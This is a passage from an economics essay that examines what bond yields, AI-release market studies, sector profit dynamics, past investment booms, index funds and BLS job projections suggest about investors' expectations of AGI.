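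Even a clear rise in real interest rates would be hard to attribute to AGI. The 30-year real rate rose from −0.4 to 1.6 percent during 2022, and Chow and colleagues thought that high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more likely causes than AI. Slower population growth, aging and longer retirements also affect rates by changing how much people save.

AI investment is another possible cause of higher real interest rates, because companies that build data centers compete with other borrowers for money. The $15 trillion investment boom that J.P. Morgan expects could therefore raise real rates even if AGI never arrived.

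A real rate of about 3 percent is compatible with a wide range of beliefs. In the table above, the rate is close to that level both with no chance of AGI and with a 20 percent chance of AGI followed by 3.5 percent growth. A 3 percent rate is much harder to reconcile with a widely held belief that AGI is likely before 2040 and will make nearly everyone rich.

### Whether growth and interest rates really move together

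The argument depends on real rates rising when people expect faster growth. Earlier research found a modest or even negative relationship, but much of it estimated expected inflation from past inflation, a method that can be badly wrong when prices change quickly. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) used inflation-linked bonds where possible, because these show the real rate directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

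They also used surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. In the formula, this suggests an aversion to uneven consumption of about 0.5. Explosive growth would then give a real rate of 16 percent rather than 31, still far above anything in the data.

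The survey results support the direction of the effect but not its size. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10 percent of the variation in changes in real rates. The paper excludes cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a point between consecutive surveys, although it reports that including them did not change the direction of the results. A jump in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent would be at least 56 times as large as any change it kept.

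The evidence on extinction is more indirect because nobody can measure how the risk has changed over time. It comes mostly from how people respond to news about their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people invest less in a future they may not see, but bond investors may not react the same way to a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction.

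### Objections to reading timelines from bond yields

**Few investors can act on the belief that AGI is coming.** A small group with this belief cannot move a market worth trillions of dollars by itself. Its members could bet against long-term government bonds, but they might lose money for years before others agreed with them. If AGI then killed everyone, they could not collect, and if it made everyone rich, the winnings would matter less to them.

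Chow and colleagues reply that such investors do not have to wait for AGI, because they profit as soon as other investors change their minds. They estimated that a three-point rise in long-term rates would be worth about $1 trillion to people who had bet against US government debt, and a gain that large should attract attention. They also suggested that a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would fall by 60 percent. That is too high, because each further rise in yields lowers bond prices by less than the one before. A 20-year zero-coupon bond would fall by about 44 percent if its yield rose from 1.6 to 4.6 percent. The possible gain is still large, but that does not show that prices are already right. Investors may also change their minds suddenly, as several AI forecasters did in November 2026.

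The simple formula treats growth as known, but people who expect AGI to make them either much richer or much poorer may save in case they become poorer. Suppose someone has an even chance of doubling or halving their income over the next ten years. Their income would rise by 25 percent on average, and if that rise were certain, the formula would give a real interest rate of about 3.3 percent. With the gamble, the person would be willing to lend at a real rate as low as about −1.2 percent, because a dollar is worth four times as much to them if their income halves as it is if it doubles.

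Chow and colleagues tested a mild version of this objection. When they added a 20 percent chance that the economy would stop growing by 2053, the prospect of transformative AI still raised the 30-year rate by 2.1 percentage points. However, many workers would fear losing their livelihood to AGI, which is much more frightening than a stagnant economy, so the test doesn't answer the more serious form of the objection.

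If only AI company shareholders become rich, everyone else will still have reason to save. The paper argues that wealthy people influence asset prices the most, so their reduced desire to save would dominate. It also argues that growth of 30 percent would be impossible without benefits for the whole economy. Both points are plausible, but the first assumes that the people who gain from AI are also the ones whose decisions set the price of safe bonds.

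**Growth may not make money less valuable.** Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not one thing. If AGI led to new products, such as treatments that added 30 years of healthy life, a rich person might want an extra dollar as much as ever. People who care mainly about being richer than their neighbors would also have no reason to save less if everyone's income rose together.

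The original essay presented the link between growth and interest rates as a feature of every mainstream model, but the 2023 paper lists exceptions of this kind, which makes the conclusion less certain. Low yields could mean that investors doubt AGI is near, or that they expect it and think they will still need their savings.

### What happens to bond yields when AI companies release new models

If investors take transformative AI seriously, bond yields should move when investors learn something important about it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests this on major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi studied government bonds rather than shares because news about AI can change share prices through both expected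 profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

Long-term yields fell around AI model releases. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks after a release. It usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts sometimes had early access to the models.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved earlier, as it did with 17 releases, or later, as it did with 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. Changes in yields around the other 13 were small enough to be due to chance.

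Many other things moved bond markets in those years, so the authors used two main tests to see whether the pattern could be a coincidence. In the first, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years and checked how often yields moved as much as they did around the releases. In the second, they kept the release dates fixed and shifted the record of yields backward and forward by up to 199 trading days. The shift test requires many months of later data, so it leaves out releases after July 7, 2025. The table gives the p-values, which are the probabilities of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect. The authors adjusted them for testing many bonds at once.

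| Test | All releases, 15 trading days either side | All releases, 30 days either side | Releases that brought AGI closer, 15 days | Releases that brought AGI closer, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 | 0.030 | 0.120 |

By the common significance threshold of p < 0.05, the evidence is fairly good for releases that brought AGI closer and mixed for releases as a whole. In a further test, larger moves in the Metaculus date were associated with larger moves in yields over the shorter period (p = 0.003) but not the longer one (p = 0.441).

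Dropping any single release made little difference to the result, but dropping certain pairs or trios made it statistically insignificant. The falls around releases that brought AGI closer were also unusual compared with moves around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and government bond auctions.

A remaining weakness is that the releases came close together. There were 16 release dates in 2025 and about 250 trading days. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release, the average trading day fell within about two windows. The method can separate the effects of overlapping releases only by assuming that each release has the same effect and that the effects add up.

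### What the fall in yields could mean

If news of faster AI progress raises expected growth, the formula at the start of this section implies that yields should rise after each release, but Andrews and Farboodi found that they fell. Taken literally, the formula implies that investors expected less growth after each release, or thought extinction less likely. A lower chance of unlimited abundance would also lower yields, because money would be as useless if everyone had everything as it would be if everyone were dead.

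The implied changes are too large to believe. With an aversion of 2, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, the total of 1.47 points would remove most of the economy's usual 2 percent growth. Alternatively, each release would have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or 2.93 points in total. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these numbers may seem surprisingly large and that their model is restrictive, and they consider several other explanations.

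*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, argues that progress in AI makes US government debt safer because faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending. Under the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 points a year slower for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the reverse effect. Lustig, Kung and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 points would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 points, though another passage in the same post gives 1.01 points. An extra half a point would hold the debt to about 124 percent of GDP in 2055, compared with 172 percent in the official baseline.

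On their numbers, a small change in investors' expectations would explain the fall in yields. In an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's data, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points over 15 days, which would require expected productivity growth to rise by only about 0.013 percentage points. That is more believable than the collapse in growth expectations that the simple formula requires.

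But other prices do not fit this explanation well. If US government debt had become safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting change in its price. Corporate bond yields also fell, and the gap between corporate and government yields did not widen, as it should have if only government debt had become safer. AI news may also have made some companies seem safer, though, which would hide the effect of safer government debt on that gap.

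Applying the debt explanation to AGI requires further assumptions. Lustig and his coauthors warn that Congress may give the extra revenue away, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003. The rules of thumb also describe an economy in which most people earn taxable wages. If AGI replaced most workers, the government would need to collect much more tax from the owners of capital, and spending on people without jobs would probably rise.

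Another explanation is that AI makes rich people richer, and rich people save a larger share of their income. Their extra savings would push yields down, even if everyone expected to become better off.

None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not rise when a release pushed the Metaculus date later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were not really bad news. On a separate Metaculus question, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others. This is weak support, because most of those changes came in 2022 and 2023, after which the probability was already above 95 percent.

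### Open and closed models

The pattern also depends on which models are included. Andrews and Farboodi's main sample contains closed flagship models, whose developers keep the inner workings private. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models. Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. With both kinds combined, the effect was roughly zero.

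Björkegren checked whether something other than openness could explain the difference. The models' performance, their distance from the best model of the day and whether they came from China did not explain it. Neither did the direction of the Metaculus forecast, which mattered a great deal in Andrews and Farboodi's results. The two studies used different samples, but Björkegren's result on the forecast is a reason to doubt that investors were reacting to AGI timelines in particular.

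Yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones, though the rise was less certain. Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors may care about who will profit from AI as well as how capable it is. A closed model could concentrate the gains in a few companies, while an open one could lead many firms to borrow and invest in their own AI, which would push yields up. Björkegren doesn't claim to know which explanation is right.

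The release studies suggest that bond investors notice AI, but they cannot show that investors expect AGI. Yields could respond to a new model because it changes expected corporate borrowing, inflation or tax revenue over the next ten years. Anyone using bond yields to forecast AGI would first have to know why yields moved.

### How competition and inequality could change rates

The economist Caleb Maresca has built two models of how AGI would affect interest rates, and they give opposite results. The first, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assumes that AI will take over all human work and that each household will receive a share of AI's earnings in proportion to its wealth on the day AGI arrives. Households therefore try to build up wealth before that day.

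If wealth affects who controls AI, people have a strong reason to own capital, such as shares in companies. Lending money brings no claim on AI's future earnings, so lenders demand a high interest rate. The one-year real rate rises to about 10 percent with Cotra's timelines and 16 percent with Metaculus's, compared with about 3 percent when wealth doesn't affect who controls AI. The 30-year rate rises to about 12 percent, compared with 6 to 7 percent. Every household gives up consumption to save more, but none gets ahead because the others do the same.

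The model also implies that households would initially save about 80 percent of economic output. Maresca calls this extreme and expects real households to react much less. The model's households all start with the same wealth and believe the same timelines, which makes the race far more intense than it would be in a country where most people have never thought about AGI. The model is useful for showing how AGI could raise both saving and interest rates before it arrives, but the 10 to 16 percent figures are not a realistic forecast.

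Maresca's later model drops the assumption that households are alike. In the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most human labor and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI moves wealth toward people who own risky assets. People who depend on wages and safe savings expect to become poorer, so they are willing to hold safe bonds at very low rates.

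Yields could then be low even if people widely expected AGI, which undermines Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument more seriously than any doubt about market efficiency. The second model also seems more realistic in one respect, since people differ greatly in how much they own. But it shows only that low rates are possible after AGI. If the gains were spread more evenly, for example through taxes or public ownership, the simple formula would again be a better guide.

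The two models suggest very different risks for a household. In the first, long-term bonds bought today lose much of their value when others begin to expect AGI. In the second, those bonds keep their value, but people who hold only safe assets earn almost nothing on new savings while the economy grows more than five times as fast as before.

### Why faster growth may not raise share prices

Faster growth increases expected dividends, but it can also increase the rate at which investors discount them. In an earlier example, dividend growth of 15 percent a year from 2041 to 2050 made a share worth 81 times its next dividend instead of 40, assuming the discount rate stayed at 7 percent. If the discount rate rises to 17.5 percent for those ten years, the share is again worth roughly 40 times its next dividend.

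Which effect is larger depends on how strongly people dislike uneven consumption. Suppose that the discount rate in the dividend formula is the real interest rate plus 4 percentage points for risk, and that dividends grow as fast as the economy. The table shows what happens if growth rises permanently from 2 to 3 percent.

| Aversion to uneven consumption | Price at 2% growth (multiple of next dividend) | Price at 3% growth | Change |
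|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 28.6 | +14% |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | None |
| 2 | 14.3 | 12.5 | −12.5% |

Economists disagree about the right value. Those who study asset prices usually assume an aversion below 1, while those who study the wider economy often assume one above 1. Chow and colleagues cite a study of mortgage borrowers that implies a value of 10, which would make share prices fall sharply on news of faster growth. Their own survey results suggest a value of about 0.5, which would make prices rise.

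Share prices are therefore a poor guide to whether investors expect AGI. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting change in the S&P 500 index or in Nvidia's share price around the releases that moved bond yields. Investors may have learned nothing about profits, or higher expected profits and a change in the discount rate may have canceled each other out.

Dividends may also grow at a different rate from the economy. If AGI shifts income from workers to owners, dividends could outgrow the economy for many years, and share prices could rise even with a high discount rate. If a government takes over the leading AI companies, or if most of the gains go to companies that outsiders cannot invest in, owners of ordinary shares could miss much of the growth.

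High share prices can also reflect fear of AI. In *Hedging the Singularity*, whose main text was generated by AI agents, Chen (2026) models investors who worry that AI will displace them. They pay extra for AI shares because those shares would do well just when their other income disappeared. The extra amount is partly for insurance, so these investors should expect a lower average return.

Other risks could make investors demand a higher return. In Maresca's later model, the extra return investors require on shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent, while the safe rate falls to near zero. The same news could therefore raise the value of a government bond and lower the value of a share with the same expected payments. A planner who discounted uncertain income after AGI at the low bond yield would greatly overestimate its value.

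## Which sectors and companies would gain or lose

Discount rates put a price on future dividends, but someone still has to forecast the dividends, and AGI would change them by very different amounts in different industries. A forecast for the shareholders of one sector needs three inputs:

profit of today's firms = the sector's sales × its profit margin × the share of sales that today's firms keep

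The second and third inputs can matter more than the first, which is the one investors tend to argue about, because a technology can make an industry much larger while the owners of its companies become poorer.

### How sales can triple while profit falls

Suppose 100 million customers each pay $1,000 a year for a service that costs $800 to provide, and AGI cuts that cost to $285. A company with no competitors could leave the price at $1,000 and raise its annual profit from $20 billion to $71.5 billion. But if every firm in the sector can use the same AI, each has a reason to undercut the others, and the price might fall to $300. A billion people buy the service at that price.

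| | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| Profit margin | 20% | 5% |
| Profit of the whole sector | $20 billion | $15 billion |
| Share of sales kept by today's firms | 100% | 60% |
| Profit of today's firms | $20 billion | $9 billion |

The original customers save a total of $70 billion a year, and 900 million people can afford something they couldn't before. Shareholders in today's firms lose 55 percent of their profit even though sales triple, so an analyst who bought the shares after correctly predicting that growth would have lost money.

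A milder version may already be happening in China. Software companies' sales there rose 10.9 percent in the first four months of 2026 while their profits came under pressure, according to the business site Huxiu's *2026软件行业K 型分化* (2026).

### Software

Customers may stop buying programs that their own AI can write. Many software companies also charge for each employee who uses the product, so a customer that shrinks from 1,000 employees to 300 would pay 70 percent less even if it kept the software. The argument that software companies would gain is that buyers pay for more than code. Huxiu lists data, access controls, connections to other systems, legal compliance and someone to hold responsible, all of which a customer that wrote its own software would have to provide for itself.

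Investors sold US software stocks on fears of AI disruption, then returned as those fears faded. In *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, Jose (2026) reported that an index of US software and services shares fell more than 26 percent from late January to its April low. By October it had reached its highest level since November 2025, and analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8 to 20.6 percent. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, called the sell-off a misguided panic.

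The recovery left out many software companies, so a forecast for the whole sector would have been a poor guide to individual stocks. By late November, shares in the cybersecurity firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had risen 72 and 89 percent for the year, but Salesforce and Adobe had each fallen more than 30 percent and Intuit 58 percent, according to the Financial Times journalist Herbert (2026) in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

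None of this evidence tests the effects of AGI. The investors Herbert quotes have confidence in companies that have private data, loyal customers and specialist knowledge that AI can't easily imitate. AGI would by definition have most of the specialist knowledge, and it could cheaply move a customer's records to a rival's product. Private data and legal responsibility would protect a company for longer. The sector's sales could well keep growing, but its profit margins look vulnerable.

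### Health care

AGI could raise drug companies' sales by finding treatments for diseases that have none, and people would probably spend more on staying alive as they got richer. A company with a new patent could charge far more than the drug costs to make. But a patent protects a molecule rather than the treatment of a disease, so if AGI let a rival design a different molecule for the same disease within months, the two companies would have to compete on price much sooner.

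Clinical trials and licensing slow newcomers, which should help today's drug companies survive. But most drugs on sale in 2026 will lose patent protection by 2040 with or without AGI, so a drug company's profits in the 2040s depend mainly on drugs it has not developed yet.

Hospitals and insurers face different limits on what they could gain from AGI. Much of a hospital's work is physical, so AGI alone would cut its costs less than a software company's. US law requires health insurers to spend at least 80 or 85 percent of premiums on care, depending on the market. At the 80 percent limit, an insurer that pays $80 for care can charge $100 and keep $20 for its costs and profit. If the cost of care fell to $40, it could charge only $50 and keep $10.

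### Energy and land

Data centers need electricity, and power plants take years to build, so owners of existing plants could profit from a shortage. *By the dawn's early light*, a UBS bank commentary by Hoffmann-Burchardi, compares the present growth in demand with the start of the electrical age in the early 1900s. Electric utilities usually have a local monopoly, so they are likely to survive.

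But regulators set many utilities' prices, which limits how much their shareholders can gain from a boom. AGI might also help engineers design cheaper solar panels, batteries or reactors. Cheap power would be excellent for the economy but would hurt anyone who had recently bought an expensive plant. Investors would do even worse with plants built for data centers that never open.

The value of land is harder for competition to erode. If AGI makes most goods cheap, people will have more to spend on living in places they like, and nobody can manufacture more beachfront. But much urban land is valuable because it is close to jobs. AGI could replace office workers, and a city that needed half as many of them would have many empty offices. Cheaper construction and self-driving cars would also let more people live well farther from the center.

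J.P. Morgan Asset Management considers funds that own apartments, shops and offices to have little exposure to AI, according to Institutional Investor's *Investors Need to Go Beyond Traditional Diversification Rules*. That is true of what they own and finance today, but AGI could still affect office rents.

### Banking

Banks employ many people to do mental work, so AGI could lower their costs, and an investment boom would increase the demand for loans. Licenses and government deposit insurance make it hard for newcomers to replace existing banks.

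Banks' profits are fragile, though. Many customers leave money in accounts that pay very little interest, and an AI assistant could move it every night to whichever bank pays most. Suppose a bank makes a profit of $1 a year on $100 of assets and holds $80 of deposits. If competition forces it to pay 1.25 percentage points more on those deposits, its profit disappears.

The other danger is that borrowers stop paying. Lenders are already nervous about software companies. Yields on risky loans to them rose from about 9 percent at the start of 2026 to more than 13 percent in November, compared with less than 10 percent for risky loans in general, according to CFi.CN's *AI重创软件股 650亿债务墙2028逼近* (2026). About $65 billion of these loans come due in 2028 and 2029, and roughly $45 billion of that is rated B− or lower, well below investment grade. Private funds hold such loans as well as banks. A much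 larger problem would arise if AGI cut the wages of people with mortgages. A bank with $10 of capital for every $100 of assets is insolvent once it loses 10 percent of the value of those assets.

### Who would keep the profits

Suppose AI does work each year that used to cost employers $10 trillion in wages, and the computing costs $1 trillion. If only one developer sold such AI, it could charge almost $10 trillion. If ten developers offered equally good systems, competition would push the price toward $1 trillion. The other $9 trillion would go first to the firms that use AI and then, if those firms also compete, to their customers.

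AI developers could earn large profits because very few companies can afford to train the best models. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could also grow until nobody else can catch up. But customers can switch between models easily, and open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge. Jared Gross of J.P. Morgan, writing in Chief Investment Officer's *Steering a Course Through the AI Capital Investment Boom*, expects competition among models to push prices down.

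Chip makers are in a stronger position for now because they collect revenue while data centers are being built, as Gupta and Roberts (2026) point out in *AI's next act doesn't have to choose*. But their sales fall if construction slows, even while total computing capacity keeps growing. If the world's capacity rises from 100 to 200 units in one year and to 250 in the next, chip sales fall by half, from 100 units to 50. High margins also attract new factories. J.P. Morgan expects the unusually high margins of South Korean chip makers to shrink as supply expands, Yoon (2026) reports in *JP모간 "AI 투자 확대에 장기 기대수익률 상승⋯美 대형주 7.5%*.

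Owners of other scarce inputs, such as copper mines or sites with a grid connection, would profit for as long as the shortage lasts. A shortage of grid connections may last a few years, while a shortage of land in desirable places could last indefinitely. An investor who expects AGI therefore also has to predict which inputs will still be scarce afterward, and those inputs could change several times before 2061.

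### Railroads, electricity and the internet

| Boom | Investment | Share prices | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads, 1865–1879 | Averaged about 2.5% of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s, with a peak of nearly 5% | US shares fell 25% in the panic of 1873 | Barely 100 of 350 railroads paid dividends in late 1872; a third of railroad bonds had stopped paying interest within two years of the crash |
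| Electricity and cars, 1900–1932 | Part of a wider investment surge in the 1920s | Fell 70% after inflation from 1901 to 1920, and 80% in the three years after 1929 | Samuel Insull's network of electric utilities collapsed in 1932 |
| Internet, 1995–2002 | Information technology rose from 3% to nearly 5% of GDP | The Nasdaq Composite fell 78% from 2000 to 2002 | Many internet and telecom firms failed; only 7% of fiber-optic capacity was in use in 2002 |

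Most of the investment figures, and the figures on railroad dividends and bonds, come from Ahamed's *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (2026). The 25 percent fall comes from Financial History (2023), and the fiber figure comes from J.P. Morgan Asset Management.

The railroads were useful but still ruined many of their investors. The US network doubled to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, but companies built duplicate lines and ran track through states with too few people to fill the trains. More than three-quarters of the money came from bonds. The banker Jay Cooke promised to raise $100 million for a second transcontinental line but had raised only $14 million by early 1873, so he lent the railroad his depositors' money. When his bank failed in September, the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days. Significant expansion didn't resume until 1879, yet railroads went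 on to drive US growth for half a century.

RCA dominated early broadcasting and survived the crash, but it later lost ground to IBM in computing (Finaeon, 2026).

J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *AI-conscious asset allocation*, published in September 2026, studied five past investment booms and found that early leaders ran into trouble in nearly every case. Some industries then went through long periods of competition, failure and mergers, while others soon had a single dominant firm. AI developers' shareholders need the second outcome, but the study gives no simple rule for predicting which will occur.

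Five cases are a small sample, and other reviews of the same history find less of a pattern. HB Wealth's *Lessons from Investment Booms Past* concludes that share prices have not followed a consistent boom-and-bust cycle over the last 150 years, and that at least one investment boom had no visible effect on them. Vanguard's *Cumulative returns of the broad U.S. stock market* compares eight-year periods around five booms, including AI. In some periods, returns approached or passed 100 percent before declining, and in some they ended below the long-term trend.

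### Why shares can fall when a technology succeeds

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) explains these crashes without assuming that anyone made a mistake, whereas the usual explanation is overexcited investors. When a technology is new and few firms use it, nobody knows how productive it will be, but its failure would hurt only those firms. Investors can spread that risk across many shares, so they don't demand much extra return for it. Good news then pushes prices up.

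As the technology improves, the whole economy becomes likely to adopt it. Everyone's wealth then depends on how well it works, so investors can no longer remove the risk by owning many different shares. They demand a higher return, and share prices fall, most of all for the technology's own companies.

A saver could not profit from knowing this, because investors in the model can't tell beforehand which technologies will spread, and so they never expect prices to fall. Historians see a bubble each time because they study only the technologies that spread.

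The evidence fits Pástor and Veronesi's model reasonably well. Between 1997 and 2002 the sensitivity of Nasdaq shares to the overall market doubled and their volatility tripled, and US productivity growth accelerated sharply after 2002. Railroad shares also fell more than others up to 1857, about when Pástor and Veronesi think large-scale adoption of railroads became certain. But two episodes can't establish a theory, and in the simplest version of the model the decision whether to adopt the technology comes on a fixed date. Pástor and Veronesi report similar results when the date can vary, but later researchers who reexamined the model found that bubbles don't arise naturally if firms can adopt at any time.

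### How far AGI resembles the earlier booms

Ahamed puts AI spending at 2 to 3 percent of GDP, which is about the right size for the comparison. Ahamed also sees the same incentive to overbuild, because each company thinks the winner's reward will be enormous, even if the companies are collectively investing too much.

Two differences make an early collapse less likely. More than 70 percent of the data center capacity under construction already has a tenant, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, whereas the fiber networks of 2002 were nearly empty. The largest builders are also rich enough to subsidize AI for years. In its study of past booms, the firm calls this financial strength a "double-edged sword", because it prevents the failures that ended earlier booms and so may allow overinvestment to continue longer. The leases don't guarantee income either, because an AI company that runs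 out of money will stop paying.

The larger difference is that AGI could do a company's own work, such as writing software, designing drugs or assessing loans, whereas a railroad carried a manufacturer's goods but couldn't run the factory. AGI might therefore allow small newcomers to compete with established firms in many sectors at once. The earlier booms are a good guide to how investors finance an expensive new technology, but a much poorer one to how many companies outside the technology sector would survive it.

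### Whether a broad index fund solves the problem

An index fund buys shares in every large listed company in proportion to each company's value, so its owner doesn't have to guess which ones will benefit. If AGI ruins Intuit and enriches a chip maker, the fund's gain on the chip maker can offset its loss on Intuit. Because a company can lose at most 100 percent of its value but can gain far more, large gains in a few companies can make up for losses in many others.

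This protection starts only when a company lists its shares. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 19, 2026, and closed its first day up 17 percent with a value of about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. These figures imply that the public bought only about 5 percent of the company, at a price that valued all of it at about $1.5 trillion. Founders, employees and private investors had received nearly all the growth before then. Index funds had a small indirect stake through Amazon and Alphabet, which were early investors. Someone who bought at the offer price will make ten times their money only if Anthropic becomes worth about $15 trillion.

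New companies also dilute an index fund after they list, because the fund has to sell a little of everything else to buy them. It therefore owns a shrinking fraction of the market. *Drifting apart* (Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues, 2015) found that dividends per share of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than the total dividends of US companies, and attributed most of the gap to new firms.

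Over the 35 years until the 30-year-old saver retires in 2061, a 2-point gap cuts the fund's dividends to about half of what they would be if they grew as fast as total dividends. If AGI led to so many new firms that the gap doubled to 4 points, the fund's dividends would be only about a quarter of what they would be without the gap. The fund's owners aren't cheated, because it pays market prices for shares in new firms, but a forecaster can't assume that a fund bought today will share fully in the economy's growth after AGI.

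*Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2012) models an economy in which innovation lowers the profits of existing firms and makes older workers' skills less valuable. An older worker whose savings are all in today's companies could then see their savings and the value of their skills fall together.

Today's S&P 500 is also concentrated in AI. *Eye on the Market Outlook 2026* (Cembalest, 2026) attributes 65 to 75 percent of the index's earnings, profits and capital spending since the release of ChatGPT to 42 AI-related companies. Gross argues that skilled managers can do better than a fund that follows investors' current view of which companies will win. Some may, but J.P. Morgan earns fees from active management, and investors' repeated changes of mind in 2026 suggest that picking winners is very hard. A broad index fund is still a sensible choice for investors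 who don't know which listed companies will gain. Adding foreign and smaller companies makes it broader, but it can't include companies that don't exist yet.

### AI spending and share prices in 2026

According to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, the largest cloud companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025 and is approaching $800 billion in 2026, about ten times the 2019 level. Institutional Investor reports that the firm's central forecast is for AI investment to peak at about $1.2 trillion a year before 2030.

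Investors became less comfortable with this in the autumn. By November 2 the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 had fallen at least 10 percent from a recent peak for the third time in the year. MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026) quotes a strategist who thought people were questioning their assumption that all AI spending was worthwhile. On November 25 the index was 20 percent below its October record, a loss of more than $8.5 trillion. Six chip companies accounted for over 60 percent of the fall, according to ifeng's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026).

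In early October the main index of US chip shares was up 87.5 percent for the year. By late November the chip companies in the S&P 500, a somewhat different group, were slightly down for the year and had fallen behind software companies. A strategist at Deutsche Bank told Herbert that investors now saw chips as they had seen software six to nine months earlier.

Anthropic's share price was just as volatile. It fell below the $83 offer price on November 24, three trading days after the debut, and by December 4 Fortune reported that it was about 45 percent above the offer price. With about 18 billion shares, that is a rise of nearly $700 billion in market value in ten days.

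Borrowing makes such swings more dangerous. AI spending has turned cash flow negative at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, ifeng reports, so more of the money must come from lenders. In late November the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters. It called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to others. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

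### Why a crash would not settle whether AGI is near

Several causes of November's fall had little to do with AI's capabilities. Nvidia's shares dropped when Jensen Huang left as its head and jumped 31 percent in a day after he returned. Opponents of new data centers won seats in the US midterm elections, and investors feared new limits on construction. Share prices also depend on interest rates, whether competition removes the profits, and whether a government might tax or seize them. For any of these reasons, shareholders could earn less than they expected even if AGI arrives on schedule.

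If Pástor and Veronesi are right, stock prices may even fall because adoption has become likely. Nasdaq shares reached their lowest point in 2002, just before the internet became more useful than ever.

A crash would still be some evidence, since disappointing AI is one possible cause. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving before 2040. They think AI shares have a 50 percent chance of crashing along the way if AGI does arrive by then and a 60 percent chance if it doesn't. After a crash, the probability of AGI should fall to

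(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.36.

A drop in the probability of AGI before 2040 from 40 to 36 percent would hardly change a retirement plan. The probability would fall further if the crash also cut off funding for new chips and data centers, because AI developers need them to build more capable systems. Railroad construction took about six years to recover after 1873, and a similar pause in AI investment could delay AGI from the mid-2030s until after 2040.

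## Job projections and the evidence so far

Investors can spread their money over many companies, but most people train for one occupation at a time. In the United States, the main official guide to choosing an occupation comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which projects employment ten years ahead in about 800 occupations. In August 2026, BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) showed US employment growing 3.5 percent, from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. That is less than a third of the 10.9 percent growth in the previous decade.

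### How BLS projects jobs

BLS's *Employment Projections*, a chapter of its methods handbook, describes six steps:

1. **Labor force.** BLS extends the past trend in the share of people who work or look for work, separately by age, sex, race and ethnicity. It applies these shares to the Census Bureau's population projections.
2. **Total output.** A model of the whole economy combines the labor force with expected output per hour.
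3. **Final demand.** BLS divides total output among the things that households, businesses, governments and foreign buyers will want, using 205 categories.
4. **Industry output.** Car buyers don't buy steel directly, but carmakers do. Tables of who supplies whom show how much each industry has to produce.
5. **Industry employment.** An equation for each industry relates hours of work to output, wages, prices and a time trend that stands for technology.
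6. **Occupations.** BLS splits each industry's jobs among occupations, and adjusts the shares for changes such as new technology or outsourcing.

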